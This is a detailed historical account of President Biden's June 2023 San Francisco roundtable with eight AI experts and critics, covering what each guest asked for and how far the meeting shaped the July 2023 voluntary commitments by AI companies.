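# President Biden's June 2023 San Francisco Meeting with AI Experts and Critics

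## The meeting, its guests and its reception

On 20 June 2023, President Joe Biden met eight AI experts and critics at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco and discussed the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence with them for about 90 minutes. The guests came from universities, nonprofits and advocacy groups, and none of them ran a large AI company. The meeting fell between two better-known White House events. On 4 May, the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came to the White House to hear the administration's concerns, and on 21 July, seven AI companies announced voluntary commitments there on safety, security and trust. On 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

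It is hard to establish whether the eight guests influenced the pledges or the order, because the only accounts of the discussion are those that guests gave afterwards. Reporters heard only Biden's opening remarks, and the White House has not published a transcript of the rest.

### Washington and AI in the spring of 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, made AI an urgent subject for the White House. Its popularity intensified a race among Microsoft, Google and Meta, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’*. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI came from inside the industry. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other technology figures called on AI labs to pause training advanced systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak more openly about the risks. In May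 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI and signed a one-sentence statement that it posed a "risk of extinction."

Biden had tried ChatGPT, according to Bose and Shepardson's *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*. On 4 April, around the time of a meeting with his science and technology advisers, he said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, though he thought companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, Miller reported in *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’* (2023).

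The administration had already issued some AI policy before the meeting. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document with five protections for people affected by automated systems. The systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should respect privacy. People should know when a system is making a decision about them and should be able to turn to a human instead. In February 2023, Biden signed an order telling agencies to guard against bias when they designed or used AI and other new technologies. Neither document imposed legal duties on the companies building chatbots.

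At the May CEO meeting, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. It was the administration's first attempt to deal with these companies' leaders as a group since ChatGPT's release. The meeting lasted more than an hour, according to The Spokesman-Review. The White House readout (2023) lists the main topics as openness about AI systems, ways of testing them, and protection against malicious attacks. Biden only dropped by, telling the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger" (Boak, *Biden discusses risks, promises of artificial intelligence with tech leaders*, 2023).

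AI ethics researchers almost immediately criticized the guest list. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the AI ethics scholar Elizabeth Renieris were among the critics in an Ars Technica article, reposted in Creative Collaboration's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023). According to Tech Newsday's *Biden’s meeting with AI firms displeases ethics experts* (2023), the critics complained that the White House had left out people who had warned about AI's harms for years and, worse in their view, had invited companies that were partly responsible for the problems.

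The Fairmont guest list looks like a response to that complaint, but no official seems to have described it that way. The 4 May readout, which predates most of the criticism, already presented the CEO session as part of a wider effort to talk with advocates, researchers and civil rights groups, so the White House may simply have been continuing that effort.

Boak reported that by 20 June the office of White House chief of staff Jeff Zients was developing a set of federal actions on AI for the coming weeks, and that top officials were meeting about AI two or three times a week. Officials told CNN that they expected to unveil several measures that summer, including executive orders. Any later policy that matches a guest's request may therefore have been under consideration before the guest made it.

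### The afternoon at the Fairmont

Biden was in the Bay Area on a trip that combined official events with fundraising for his 2024 campaign. Most of the timings come from Alex Gangitano of The Hill, that day's pool reporter, who followed the president and sent notes to other journalists. In *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, Gangitano (2023) wrote that the press entered the room at 1:12 p.m. and left at 1:17, and that the motorcade left the hotel at 2:50. That leaves 93 minutes for everything after the press left. Oren Etzioni, one of the guests, put the whole session at about 90 minutes in *AI* (2023), a conversation that the Technology Policy Institute published. The meeting probably ran over, because Biden was scheduled to leave the landing zone at Crissy Field, a 13-minute drive from the hotel, at 2:30, but his helicopter took off at 3:12.

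Biden's public remarks lasted four minutes, from 1:13 to 1:17, and he announced no new AI policy, according to the White House transcript. He thanked Newsom and Prabhakar. He said that AI was already helping people search the internet and avoid traffic, and that it would change teaching and help with disease and climate change. He then cited the risks "to our society, to our economy, and our national security," and listed his administration's actions so far: the Blueprint, the February order on bias, and a strategy announced in May for funding responsible AI development.

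Biden also compared AI with social media, which he said had shown the harm that powerful technology can do "without the right safeguards in place." He said this was why he was asking Congress to pass a bipartisan privacy law that would strictly limit the collection of personal data and ban advertising targeted at children. Two of the guests, Tristan Harris and Jim Steyer, shared his concern and had campaigned for years against social media companies' treatment of their users. Biden had already made the same demand in his State of the Union address, so the concern did not originate with the meeting at the Fairmont.

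Before the press left, Biden said the vice president would meet civil rights and consumer groups the following month. He said he wanted to hear from the people at the table "because I have a lot to learn."

As reporters left, they shouted questions to Biden, all about his son Hunter, whose plea deal with federal prosecutors had become public that day. Biden smiled at the first and answered a later one with "I'm very proud of my son." The official transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records no questions about AI. It ends with a question about whether he had encouraged Hunter to take the deal, which he did not answer.

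### The guests

The White House gave the press pool a list of ten people besides the president: Newsom, Prabhakar (who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) and the eight guests.

| Guest | Post in June 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Tristan Harris | Co-founder and executive director, Center for Humane Technology | Former Google design ethicist and critic of social media |
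| Jim Steyer | Founder and chief executive, Common Sense Media | Children's advocate; his nonprofit rates media and technology for families |
| Joy Buolamwini | Founder, Algorithmic Justice League | Computer scientist who has drawn attention to racist and sexist bias in AI |
| Rob Reich | Professor of political science, Stanford University | Also an associate director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute |
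| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director, Stanford Human-Centered AI Institute | Computer scientist; formerly led AI work at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board |
| Oren Etzioni | Former chief executive, Allen Institute for AI | Computer scientist, by then working with a startup incubator |
| Jennifer Doudna | Professor of chemistry, University of California, Berkeley | Nobel laureate for work on gene editing |
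| Sal Khan | Founder and chief executive, Khan Academy | Runs a nonprofit that offers free lessons online |

A White House official explained the choice of guests to reporters, saying that some had been "outspoken on the impact of AI on jobs, children, bias and prejudice" and that others understood what AI could do for education and medicine, according to The Blaze's *Biden meets with AI experts to discuss potential 'bias and prejudice' risks*. Steyer fits the description for children, Buolamwini for bias, Khan for education and Doudna for medicine, but nobody on the list represented workers, even though the official mentioned jobs first. The administration heard from unions separately the following week, and the White House readout of that session refers back to the San Francisco meeting. The vice president's July meeting also dealt with workers' rights, according to the White House's *Readout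 of Vice President Harris's Meeting*.

The published list of attendees is incomplete. Etzioni recalled people "from National Security Council, chief of staff and so on." Gangitano's notes list the officials who left in the motorcade at 2:50, including Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, and Marc Gustafson, who ran the White House Situation Room. Etzioni may have had either of them in mind. But riding in the motorcade doesn't prove that someone attended the meeting, and no attendance record places Reed there.

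Reed's presence matters because he led the administration's work on AI policy, including its dealings with the companies and the drafting of the executive order, and because he had a long history with one of the guests. He was a senior adviser on technology policy to Steyer's organization from 2015 to 2020, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). In that period he was a lead negotiator on California's 2018 consumer privacy law, and he and Steyer both contributed to a 2020 anthology about technology and democracy, *Which Side of History?*

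Reed has a weaker link to Tristan Harris through the same organization. In February 2018, Common Sense Media and the Center for Humane Technology started Truth About Tech, a joint campaign against addictive products. Harris was then a senior fellow at Common Sense, according to Kidscreen's *Common Sense, tech insiders unite against digital addictions* (2018). He and Reed likely knew each other, since both had ties to the nonprofit at the same time, but this does not prove that they did.

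Reed returned to Common Sense Media in March 2025 as its head of AI. In May 2026 the organization launched a Youth AI Safety Institute, led by Reed, with a budget of $20 million a year, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*.

No published source shows who chose the eight guests. It is reasonable to guess that Reed chose Steyer and perhaps Harris, but Prabhakar's science office is as likely as Reed to have chosen Li or Doudna. The ties do show that Steyer, at least, did not need a 90-minute meeting to get his views to the official in charge of AI policy. That makes it harder to credit the meeting with any later policy he favored.

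### How the meeting went down

Journalists described the guests differently. *Biden meets with tech company critics on AI*, by De Vynck and Lima in The Washington Post, called them "civil society leaders" with a record of criticizing Big Tech. Democracy Now!, the left-wing news program, called them critics of the technology itself. Boak, writing for the Associated Press, called them "technology leaders" in his first sentence and, more precisely, experts "from academia and advocacy groups" further down. Engadget's headline, *President Biden meets with AI tech leaders in San Francisco*, used the vaguer description. UPI reported beforehand that several big tech executives were expected, but none came. The government's descriptions also varied, with "business and academic leaders" in the official compilation of Biden's remarks and "civil society leaders" in the readout of the union session.

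"Critics" fits Harris, Steyer and Buolamwini, the three whom the Post named, but it fits Doudna and Khan poorly. "Technology leaders" is more misleading because it suggests a second round of the May CEO meeting. CNN's reporter described the meeting better than either label does, writing that Biden had gone to San Francisco for a "non-industry perspective."

The coverage was wide but mostly shallow. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023) collects excerpts from 22 outlets, including several previews published before the meeting. Many of the other stories rely on the four minutes of public remarks because reporters had little else. Some got the basic outline of events wrong. In *President Biden in San Francisco On Day 2 of His California Visit* (2023), Symon wrote that Biden spoke to reporters after the discussion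 and visited Marin County before it, the reverse of the order in the pool notes. His article, for the California Globe, focused more on Newsom, whose constant presence at Biden's side he connected with rumors that the governor wanted to run for president.

The fundraisers also drew some attention. On Monday 19 June, the day before the Fairmont meeting, Biden attended a reception in Los Gatos at the home of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and head of AI. Reid Hoffman co-hosted it, according to the White House press pool (2023). Hoffman had invested early in OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board. The Los Angeles Times described Biden as engaging both sides over the two days, courting wealthy technology donors while his administration examined the risks of their products. That is a fair description of the schedule, but the Times offered no evidence that the donors affected AI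 policy. Gangitano's notes on the two fundraisers Biden attended on Tuesday run to several pages and include no remarks by him about AI.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, criticized the lack of AI law in the United States. He told Bennett and Conciatori of PBS NewsHour that evening that the country had little so far beyond the Blueprint, which he found very similar to one he had worked on under President Obama. He thought companies would not deal with the harms unless government made them. The European Parliament had just passed its draft of the AI Act, and Calo hoped the United States would follow Europe, but he was not optimistic.

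He had doubts about Congress and the states but did not object to the guest list. Hardly anyone else seems to have objected either. The Blaze, a conservative outlet that might have criticized the attention to bias, put "bias and prejudice" in quotation marks in its headline but reported the meeting neutrally. On the left, Democracy Now! had Buolamwini on the program two days later. The researchers who had objected in May to a room full of chief executives had less to object to in June, which may be enough to explain the lack of criticism. The meeting was also minor news, and few people outside the field would have known most of the guests' names.

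The guests came away pleased. Steyer told the Los Angeles Times that Biden had been really engaged. Reich told the San Francisco Chronicle much the same and said the president asked good questions. Later that summer, Etzioni remembered him as "focused, engaged, sharp, even witty," and he gave a similar account on a GeekWire podcast. People have reasons to speak kindly of a president who has just consulted them, and some of these guests hoped for further access. But they gave their accounts separately and to different audiences, and nobody who was there has publicly contradicted them.

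In an NPR interview on 22 June, which appears in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), Harris answered "Absolutely" when asked whether the message had been heard. When asked whether anyone had suggested specific regulations, he said the group had talked about the issues at stake and had not focused on regulatory proposals, which were coming up in his other conversations with administration officials.

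## What the participants told Biden

Harris's recollection holds for rules on AI companies, since no published account describes a guest proposing one to Biden. But at least two guests made specific requests. Joy Buolamwini asked him to stop face scans at airport checkpoints, and Oren Etzioni asked him to make immigration easier for people with AI skills.

The fullest account of the closed discussion is in the epilogue of Buolamwini's memoir, *Unmasking AI* (2023). She writes that Prabhakar opened with the possibilities of AI and then turned to its dangers, while about twenty staff members looked on. She quotes the conversation, presumably from memory, so the book is more reliable on the subjects discussed than on the exact words. Li and Reich published a joint article, Khan gave a television interview, and Harris, Etzioni and Steyer spoke to interviewers or reporters. Doudna does not seem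 to have described the meeting publicly.

### Buolamwini: a wrongful arrest and airport face scans

When her turn came, Buolamwini passed Biden a photograph of Robert Williams with his two young daughters. Detroit police had arrested Williams at home in 2020, in front of his family, after an algorithm wrongly matched his face to an image from a surveillance camera. He spent about 30 hours in jail, according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*. His arrest was the first known wrongful arrest of its kind in the United States, and police eventually told him that the computer must have got it wrong, according to Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*.

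Biden asked whether the police had arrested Williams because he was African American. Buolamwini said yes and told him that in US government tests, some face recognition programs failed 10 to 100 times more often on Asian and African American faces than on white ones.

The errors start with the photographs that developers use to train the software. A face recognition program learns from many examples which features distinguish one person from another. If most of the examples show light-skinned men, the program learns less about how other people's faces differ and is more likely to treat two strangers as the same person. In a Fresh Air interview published by the radio station WFDD, Buolamwini said she had counted the faces in some of the field's most important collections and found that they could be 70% male and more than 80% lighter-skinned. Researchers used similar collections to test their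 programs, so a program could score well and still fail often on people who barely appeared in the test.

The risk of a false match also depends on the type of search. A phone compares its user's face with one stored face, but police compare a suspect's face with a whole database, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. If a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a search through a million photos would produce about ten false matches. With an error rate ten times higher, it would produce about a hundred. Williams made a similar point when he accepted an award from Buolamwini's organization. He said everybody with a driver's license or state ID was in effect in a photo lineup.

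Better training data would reduce these errors, but Buolamwini did not think it would solve the problem. Police can trust a match that common sense should make them doubt. On Fresh Air she cited Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking. Buolamwini also told Democracy Now! that a perfectly accurate program would make it easier for governments to track people.

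So when Biden said, "What should I do?", she asked him to lead on biometric rights rather than fund better software. Biometric rights is her term for people's control over the use of their face, voice and other bodily data. She wanted the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to stop using face recognition on domestic travelers, and the government to stop using it for mass surveillance more broadly. She told Biden that the agency planned to extend its pilot program to every airport and make face scans the default. She added that European lawmakers had just voted to restrict live face recognition in public places.

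Buolamwini also told Biden that the issue had support in both parties. When she testified to Congress in 2019, Jim Jordan, a conservative Republican, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, had both wanted to push back on face recognition. In her account, Biden joked that he would have to leave because he couldn't believe it. Etzioni told the same story at the Technology Policy Institute event, but in his version Biden says "Help me, Father" and the conservative is a senator whose name Etzioni can't remember. The two accounts agree on the substance, and Biden makes no promises in either. Buolamwini remembers him getting ready to take notes before Prabhakar moved on to the next speaker.

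On Democracy Now! two days later, she repeated the call for a halt to the airport scans. She said the pilot had reached 25 airports and that many travelers did not know they could refuse. Her organization had just launched a website to collect travelers' experiences. She also said the administration should make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding through the Office of Management and Budget, and then push Congress to turn it into law. That request does not appear in her account of the meeting.

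TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* gives a broader version of her message, reporting that at the roundtable she raised the use of face recognition and biometrics in policing, education and health care. Her own account mentions only policing, airports and surveillance. In the same article she backed a bill for a federal moratorium on face recognition, and by the time of the Fresh Air interview, after the executive order, she was also applying the idea of biometric rights to cloned voices and celebrity deepfakes.

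### Harris: faked media

Harris told NPR that he had focused on "truth, trust and democracy" with Biden. He thought AI would greatly worsen the misinformation that social media already spread. His examples in the KALW transcript were a fake photograph of a bombed Pentagon and a viral video in which Biden appeared to announce a military draft. He said that fakes like these could move the stock market as well as mislead voters.

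He went further in the interview than he says he did with the president. He argued that talk of ethics and responsibility would achieve little while companies had strong incentives to release AI as fast as possible, and that making them legally liable for the harm their models caused would give them a reason to slow down. He presented this as an example from his other conversations about policy.

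Harris also wanted international limits, which he compared to the control of nuclear weapons. After the first atomic bomb, he said, people could have assumed that every country would get one, but years of work had kept the number to nine. The comparison is imperfect because, as Etzioni pointed out later that summer, inspectors can track uranium enrichment much more easily than dangerous uses of AI, which happen "in a computer somewhere."

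The NPR host, Mary Louise Kelly, reminded Harris of a talk in which he had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. When she asked whether he was in that half, he did not say, but he called the stakes incredibly high and said that people inside AI companies did not know how to safely manage even what already existed. There is no account of him raising extinction with Biden.

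Etzioni, who heard Harris's warning about fakes at the meeting, later founded TrueMedia.org, a free service that helped people check whether images, video and audio came from AI. It ran each item through several detection programs and combined their results. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology (2024), Etzioni thanked Harris for inspiring the work. He said the Pentagon example had stayed with him and that he had become obsessed with the idea of a fake appearing a day or two before a close election.

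This story is well supported. In 2023, before he founded TrueMedia the following January, Etzioni told the GeekWire podcast that election misinformation had come up in the discussion with Biden and that he wanted to work on a response. He later told GeekWire that he had not been focused on the problem before the meeting, and he said much the same to Marketplace and to the audience at Madrona's *IA Summit 2024* (2024).

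But Etzioni had been warning since 2019 that AI would speed up the spread of disinformation, according to The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes*. The meeting probably turned an existing concern into a project. Some details also changed in later accounts. Harris dated the June meeting to July, and Etzioni explained his fears with fakes from Slovakia and New Hampshire that appeared only after the meeting.

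### Li and Reich: public money for AI research

Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich told Biden that this was "America's moonshot moment for AI" and that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA, according to an article they wrote for Stanford HAI (2023) ten days after the meeting. They argued that large companies dominated AI research while universities and government played supporting roles. Li told the Los Angeles Times on the day of the meeting that investing in the public sector would ensure a healthy ecosystem, and she pointed to the benefits of AI for health, education and the environment.

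Their main proposal was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a publicly funded pool of computing power and data for researchers outside the large companies. The reasoning was that training and studying the largest AI models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which few universities can afford. Researchers who want to work on those models therefore move to companies, which also pay more, or depend on companies for access. That leaves fewer people who can study the technology independently or develop uses that would benefit the public but earn little profit. Shared public computers would let more researchers stay in universities, and Li and Reich thought the NAIRR would also help the government recruit.

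At the Fairmont, Li asked Biden for a national store of computing power and data, according to a March 2024 Washington Post article republished by ITPro Today. The article also reported that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 AI chips for all its work, while Meta planned to acquire 350,000.

Some of the figures in the Stanford article are weaker. Li and Reich cited the 2023 AI Index, an annual statistical report that their own institute publishes, and wrote that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates went into government and 65% into industry. They also wrote that in the previous year industry had produced 32 significant AI "breakthroughs," universities three and government none. According to the Post article, however, the 32 and the three are counts of significant machine learning models. A model is a trained system, but a breakthrough can also be a new theory, a dataset or a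 study that exposes a flaw. Since large models are expensive to build, the count favors rich companies. It supports Li and Reich's point about resources, but it is weaker evidence of where the important ideas came from.

They also wrote that Britain's proposal for a public research cloud was five times greater than the American one. They did not say whether they meant money, computing power or size relative to the economy, so the figure is hard to use.

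Li and Reich had an interest in the outcome, since Stanford researchers would be among the users of a national resource. Li was also a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, an investment firm whose website carried her key messages in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting*. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and guests from outside Stanford shared part of it. Harris recalled the group discussing what AI could do for cancer drugs, energy and climate change, and the need for more public interest funding to achieve it.

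### Etzioni: disabled people and skilled immigrants

Etzioni said he had three minutes, which he used to present two ideas. The first was to develop AI for people with disabilities. He reasoned that AI helps people most with the things they find hardest, so someone who has trouble seeing or walking stands to gain more from it than someone who doesn't.

Biden did not immediately take up the idea. Etzioni recalled that the president wanted to see a broader consensus, not just one guest's enthusiasm. Etzioni also thought that other parties perhaps limited Biden's ability to fund it. Buolamwini gives a consistent account, writing that several guests named priorities for federal money, including assistive technology, AI talent and the government's own AI skills, and that Biden explained how hard it was to get Congress to approve new spending or pass laws.

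Etzioni had expected that answer and moved on to something that required political will instead of money. He argued that the United States did not have enough trained AI workers and that some foreign students who earned doctorates there could not stay. Letting in more skilled workers and students, even if only in AI, would help the whole industry, he said. He joked to the audience that Biden had promised to solve the problem in the next 15 minutes, but did not say how Biden actually answered.

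Etzioni said competition with China also came up, and described it as "top of mind" for the economy and national security. That would have helped the case for talent and research money more than the case for slowing down.

### Steyer, Khan and Doudna

Steyer told the Los Angeles Times he had warned Biden that young people could be the big winners or losers of AI, and that the technology could amplify mental health problems. He also told the paper that the country could not let "a small handful of large companies" drive the future of AI, though it isn't clear whether he said this to Biden. A month later, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), he praised the White House but doubted, given the industry's history, that many companies would live up to voluntary promises.

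The last speaker, whom Buolamwini does not name, was very likely Steyer. In her account, this person told Biden that not knowing much about technology was a good thing, because most people could relate to it, and that the next generation would be the greatest beneficiaries of AI or the greatest losers. The speaker presented this as a way to win support for the investments other guests had proposed.

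The first speaker, whom she doesn't name either, was probably Khan. This speaker asked Biden to imagine a tutor for every student, described chatbots that let children talk to characters from books, and cited promising results from a pilot program. Khan Academy was then running an AI tutor called Khanmigo, which NBC Bay Area's *A closer look* (2023) mentioned when it interviewed him about the meeting that evening. A month earlier, on Amanpour and Company's *Personalized AI Tutors?* (2023), he had argued that AI could bring the biggest positive change in the history of education. He does not seem to have published a written account of what he told the president.

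Buolamwini's book is the only detailed source for Doudna's contribution. Doudna drew on her experience with CRISPR, the gene-editing method she helped invent. It could cure diseases but also change the genetic makeup of the human species, so scientists in the field had held a series of international summits to agree on limits. She suggested that Biden consider summits to set global norms for AI.

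The idea was already being discussed. Britain had announced a global summit on AI safety later that year, and Biden had recently discussed AI with Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, according to a Reuters story in the White House press roundup. Doudna was also hopeful about AI in her own field. In *The Future of ML in Biology* (2023), she predicted that machine learning would have profound effects on biological research.

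### Where the guests disagreed

The guests disagreed in their public statements, sometimes sharply, but none of the accounts of the meeting describes an argument.

Buolamwini was uneasy about the excitement over AI in schools. Her book describes the tutoring presentation politely, but she said on Democracy Now! that it had concerned her. She said the systems used models whose makers would not disclose their training data, and that workers who labeled toxic material for such models had earned a dollar or two an hour. Good results from a pilot program would not resolve her complaint, which was about how companies had built the models. She thought the industry needed to start over with better foundations, though she also said on the show that she supported beneficial uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs. She doesn't say that she raised her concerns in front of Biden.

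Etzioni and Harris disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Etzioni regarded it as a powerful tool with little or no autonomy. A self-driving car may make mistakes, he said, but its owner still tells it where to go. He therefore rejected the fear that AI would take over the world. He also saw no use in the six-month pause that Musk and others had proposed in March, because he thought foreign competitors would ignore it and gain a lead, and Musk might use the time to catch up. Harris thought the speed of release was a large part of the danger.

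Etzioni and Harris were closer on practical policy. Etzioni also wanted the law to settle who was responsible if a chatbot gave someone instructions for making a biological weapon, and he worried about AI weapons and an arms race. But he wanted to leave research largely free and regulate particular uses, while Harris wanted companies to release powerful models more slowly.

Buolamwini, like Harris, wanted restraint, but because of harms that had already happened. She said on Fresh Air that AI did not need to be superintelligent to kill people. It could do so slowly, by helping to decide who got health care, insurance or an organ transplant, or at once, if a self-driving car failed to see a pedestrian.

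The guests also disagreed about whether the government's first priority should be to promote AI development or to restrain it. Li and Reich accepted that deepfakes were a near-term threat and called for careful regulation, but they warned that stifling innovation could let another world power take the lead and deprive the country of life-saving discoveries. The San Francisco Chronicle blurred this point with a headline that had California leaders asking for a "moonshot moment" to regulate AI, when the moonshot in the Stanford article was for investment.

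The two aims can go together, because researchers with public computing power could also study the companies' models for flaws. Biden reminded his guests that a large new research program would need money from Congress. But he wouldn't have needed a new law to tell the TSA to stop scanning faces, because the agency is part of the executive branch.

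## The company pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, a month after the Fairmont meeting, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The seven companies included all four from the May CEO meeting. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the pledges "real" and "concrete" but said that managing AI's risks would also take new laws, regulations and oversight.

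### What the companies promised

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the pledges under safety, security and trust.

| Heading | Pledge | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red-teaming | Test major new models by deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm, with help from outside experts. Tests would cover weapons, hacking, bias and a model's ability to copy itself |
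| Safety | Information sharing | Join or set up a forum for sharing safety standards and news of emerging dangers |
| Security | Protection of model weights | Restrict access to the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training, which anyone who stole them could use to run it) |
| Security | Outside reporting of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses |
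| Trust | Watermarking | Mark AI-made sound and images, or attach a record of their origin |
| Trust | Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models |
| Trust | Research on societal risks | Give priority to work on bias, discrimination and privacy, and protect children |
| Trust | AI for social problems | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help train students and workers |

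The pledges were narrower than their headings suggest. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could keep those pledges without doing any more testing of the chatbots people were already using.

The watermarking pledge had further gaps. It left out text, and it covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark. It also didn't address fakes made with other companies' software. A watermark can show that an image came from a particular company's system, but an image without one may still be fake.

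The pledges had no legal force. On the day of the Fairmont meeting, a senior official had told CNN that the government would use "appropriate methods" to hold companies to their promises, but their text names no inspector or penalty. O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out the same gap in their Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The White House described the pledges as only a first step toward binding obligations.

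Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the best one each company had already made. Under the July wording, a company that never caught up with the leaders would have had no models to test, which is probably why the White House changed it. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

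### Did the Fairmont meeting shape them?

The White House fact sheet of 21 July, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the San Francisco meeting among earlier steps on AI. Biden also mentioned the meeting in his speech that day, saying he had met "some of America's top minds in technology" since seeing the chief executives in May. Some of the pledges match what the guests had told Biden. Harris had warned about faked media, Buolamwini about bias and Steyer about children.

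But the fact sheet's list covers the administration's work on AI in general, including research institutes and bias in home valuation, and it doesn't credit the guests with any of the pledges. It names 20 foreign governments that the administration had consulted on the commitments, but doesn't list the guests at the Fairmont among those consulted.

A bigger problem for the claim is that work on the commitments was well under way before the guests met Biden. On 20 June, Diamond reported in CNN's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that leading AI companies were expected to announce privacy and safety commitments by the next month and that the White House was helping to craft them. An official announcement that day also mentioned ongoing work on "securing commitments from leading AI companies," according to MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*.

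POLITICO's 2023 profile of Bruce Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, traced the pledges to the May CEO meeting. Officials told the four chief executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might accept. The White House readout of the May meeting dealt mainly with openness, testing and security, which correspond closely to the later pledges on public reporting, red-teaming and model weights.

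The watermarking pledge best matches the guests' concerns, but the profile also weakens the case that the June meeting led to it. Harris and his colleagues had briefed Reed, the official in charge of drafting the pledges, at the White House that spring. They warned that new AI tools could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech, and Reed said the briefing hardened his belief that AI would threaten people's ability to tell what was real. Reed had also helped to set up Harris's organization in 2018. Harris may well have influenced the watermarking pledge, but he could have done so through this earlier contact.

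The administration had addressed bias even earlier, in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the February order. The subject came up again in July, when Vice President Harris met with civil rights, labor and consumer groups, as Biden had announced at the Fairmont. None of her ten guests had attended the San Francisco meeting. They included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups.

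According to the White House readout, they gave the examples of scams against older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. The readout doesn't mention the pledges, in which the companies' only specific promise to workers was support for training. This meeting probably had little effect on the pledges either, since CNN had reported about a month earlier that they were coming.

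The pledges omit several of the Fairmont guests' requests, including a halt to airport face scans, public computing power for researchers and easier immigration. Only the government could have granted these requests, so their absence is weak evidence against the meeting's influence.

The discussion may still have affected the wording in the last month of drafting, particularly if Reed attended. A draft from before 20 June would help settle this, but none seems to be public. On the available evidence, the companies would probably have made much the same promises without the Fairmont meeting.

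### The "independent commitments" of 21 June

On 21 June, the White House published a summary of the Fairmont meeting and the press coverage that included "securing independent commitments from leading AI developers" among actions already taken. This could wrongly suggest that the companies had made their July pledges before the guests met Biden.

The phrase almost certainly refers to a different promise. On 4 May, the administration had announced an "independent commitment" from developers to let the public test their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) lists Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, but not Amazon, Meta or Inflection, which all signed in July. Officials were also still describing the broader commitments as unfinished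 on 20 June.

The DEF CON exercise was a public test of existing models, while most of the July pledges concerned how companies would handle future ones. Jessica Ji, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recalled in the center's *Summer of AI Action* that many people waited more than an hour to get into the exercise and that its systems crashed periodically.

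### Reception

Some critics called the pledges toothless. Administration officials replied that this was what was possible in a month, according to POLITICO. That somewhat understates the time they had, since the announcement came eleven weeks after the May CEO meeting. But more time probably wouldn't have produced binding rules, because every company was free to leave the negotiation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, welcomed the administration's effort but wanted Congress and regulators to set enforceable limits. Its *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) noted that the White House had given no method of holding the companies accountable. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, strongly supported the pledges, particularly the tests for dangerous abilities, and hoped they would lead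 to binding rules.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went beyond the pledges by supporting a licensing system for highly capable models. O'Brien and Miller reported that some smaller competitors worried such rules would help the richest companies, which could most easily afford to comply.

Among the Fairmont guests, Steyer was openly skeptical, and Etzioni's response was drier. When the interviewer at the Technology Policy Institute event asked Etzioni what he thought of the principles, he answered, "I think they're lovely, lovely principles. Can we get to work now?" But he liked the promises on transparency and testing products before launch.

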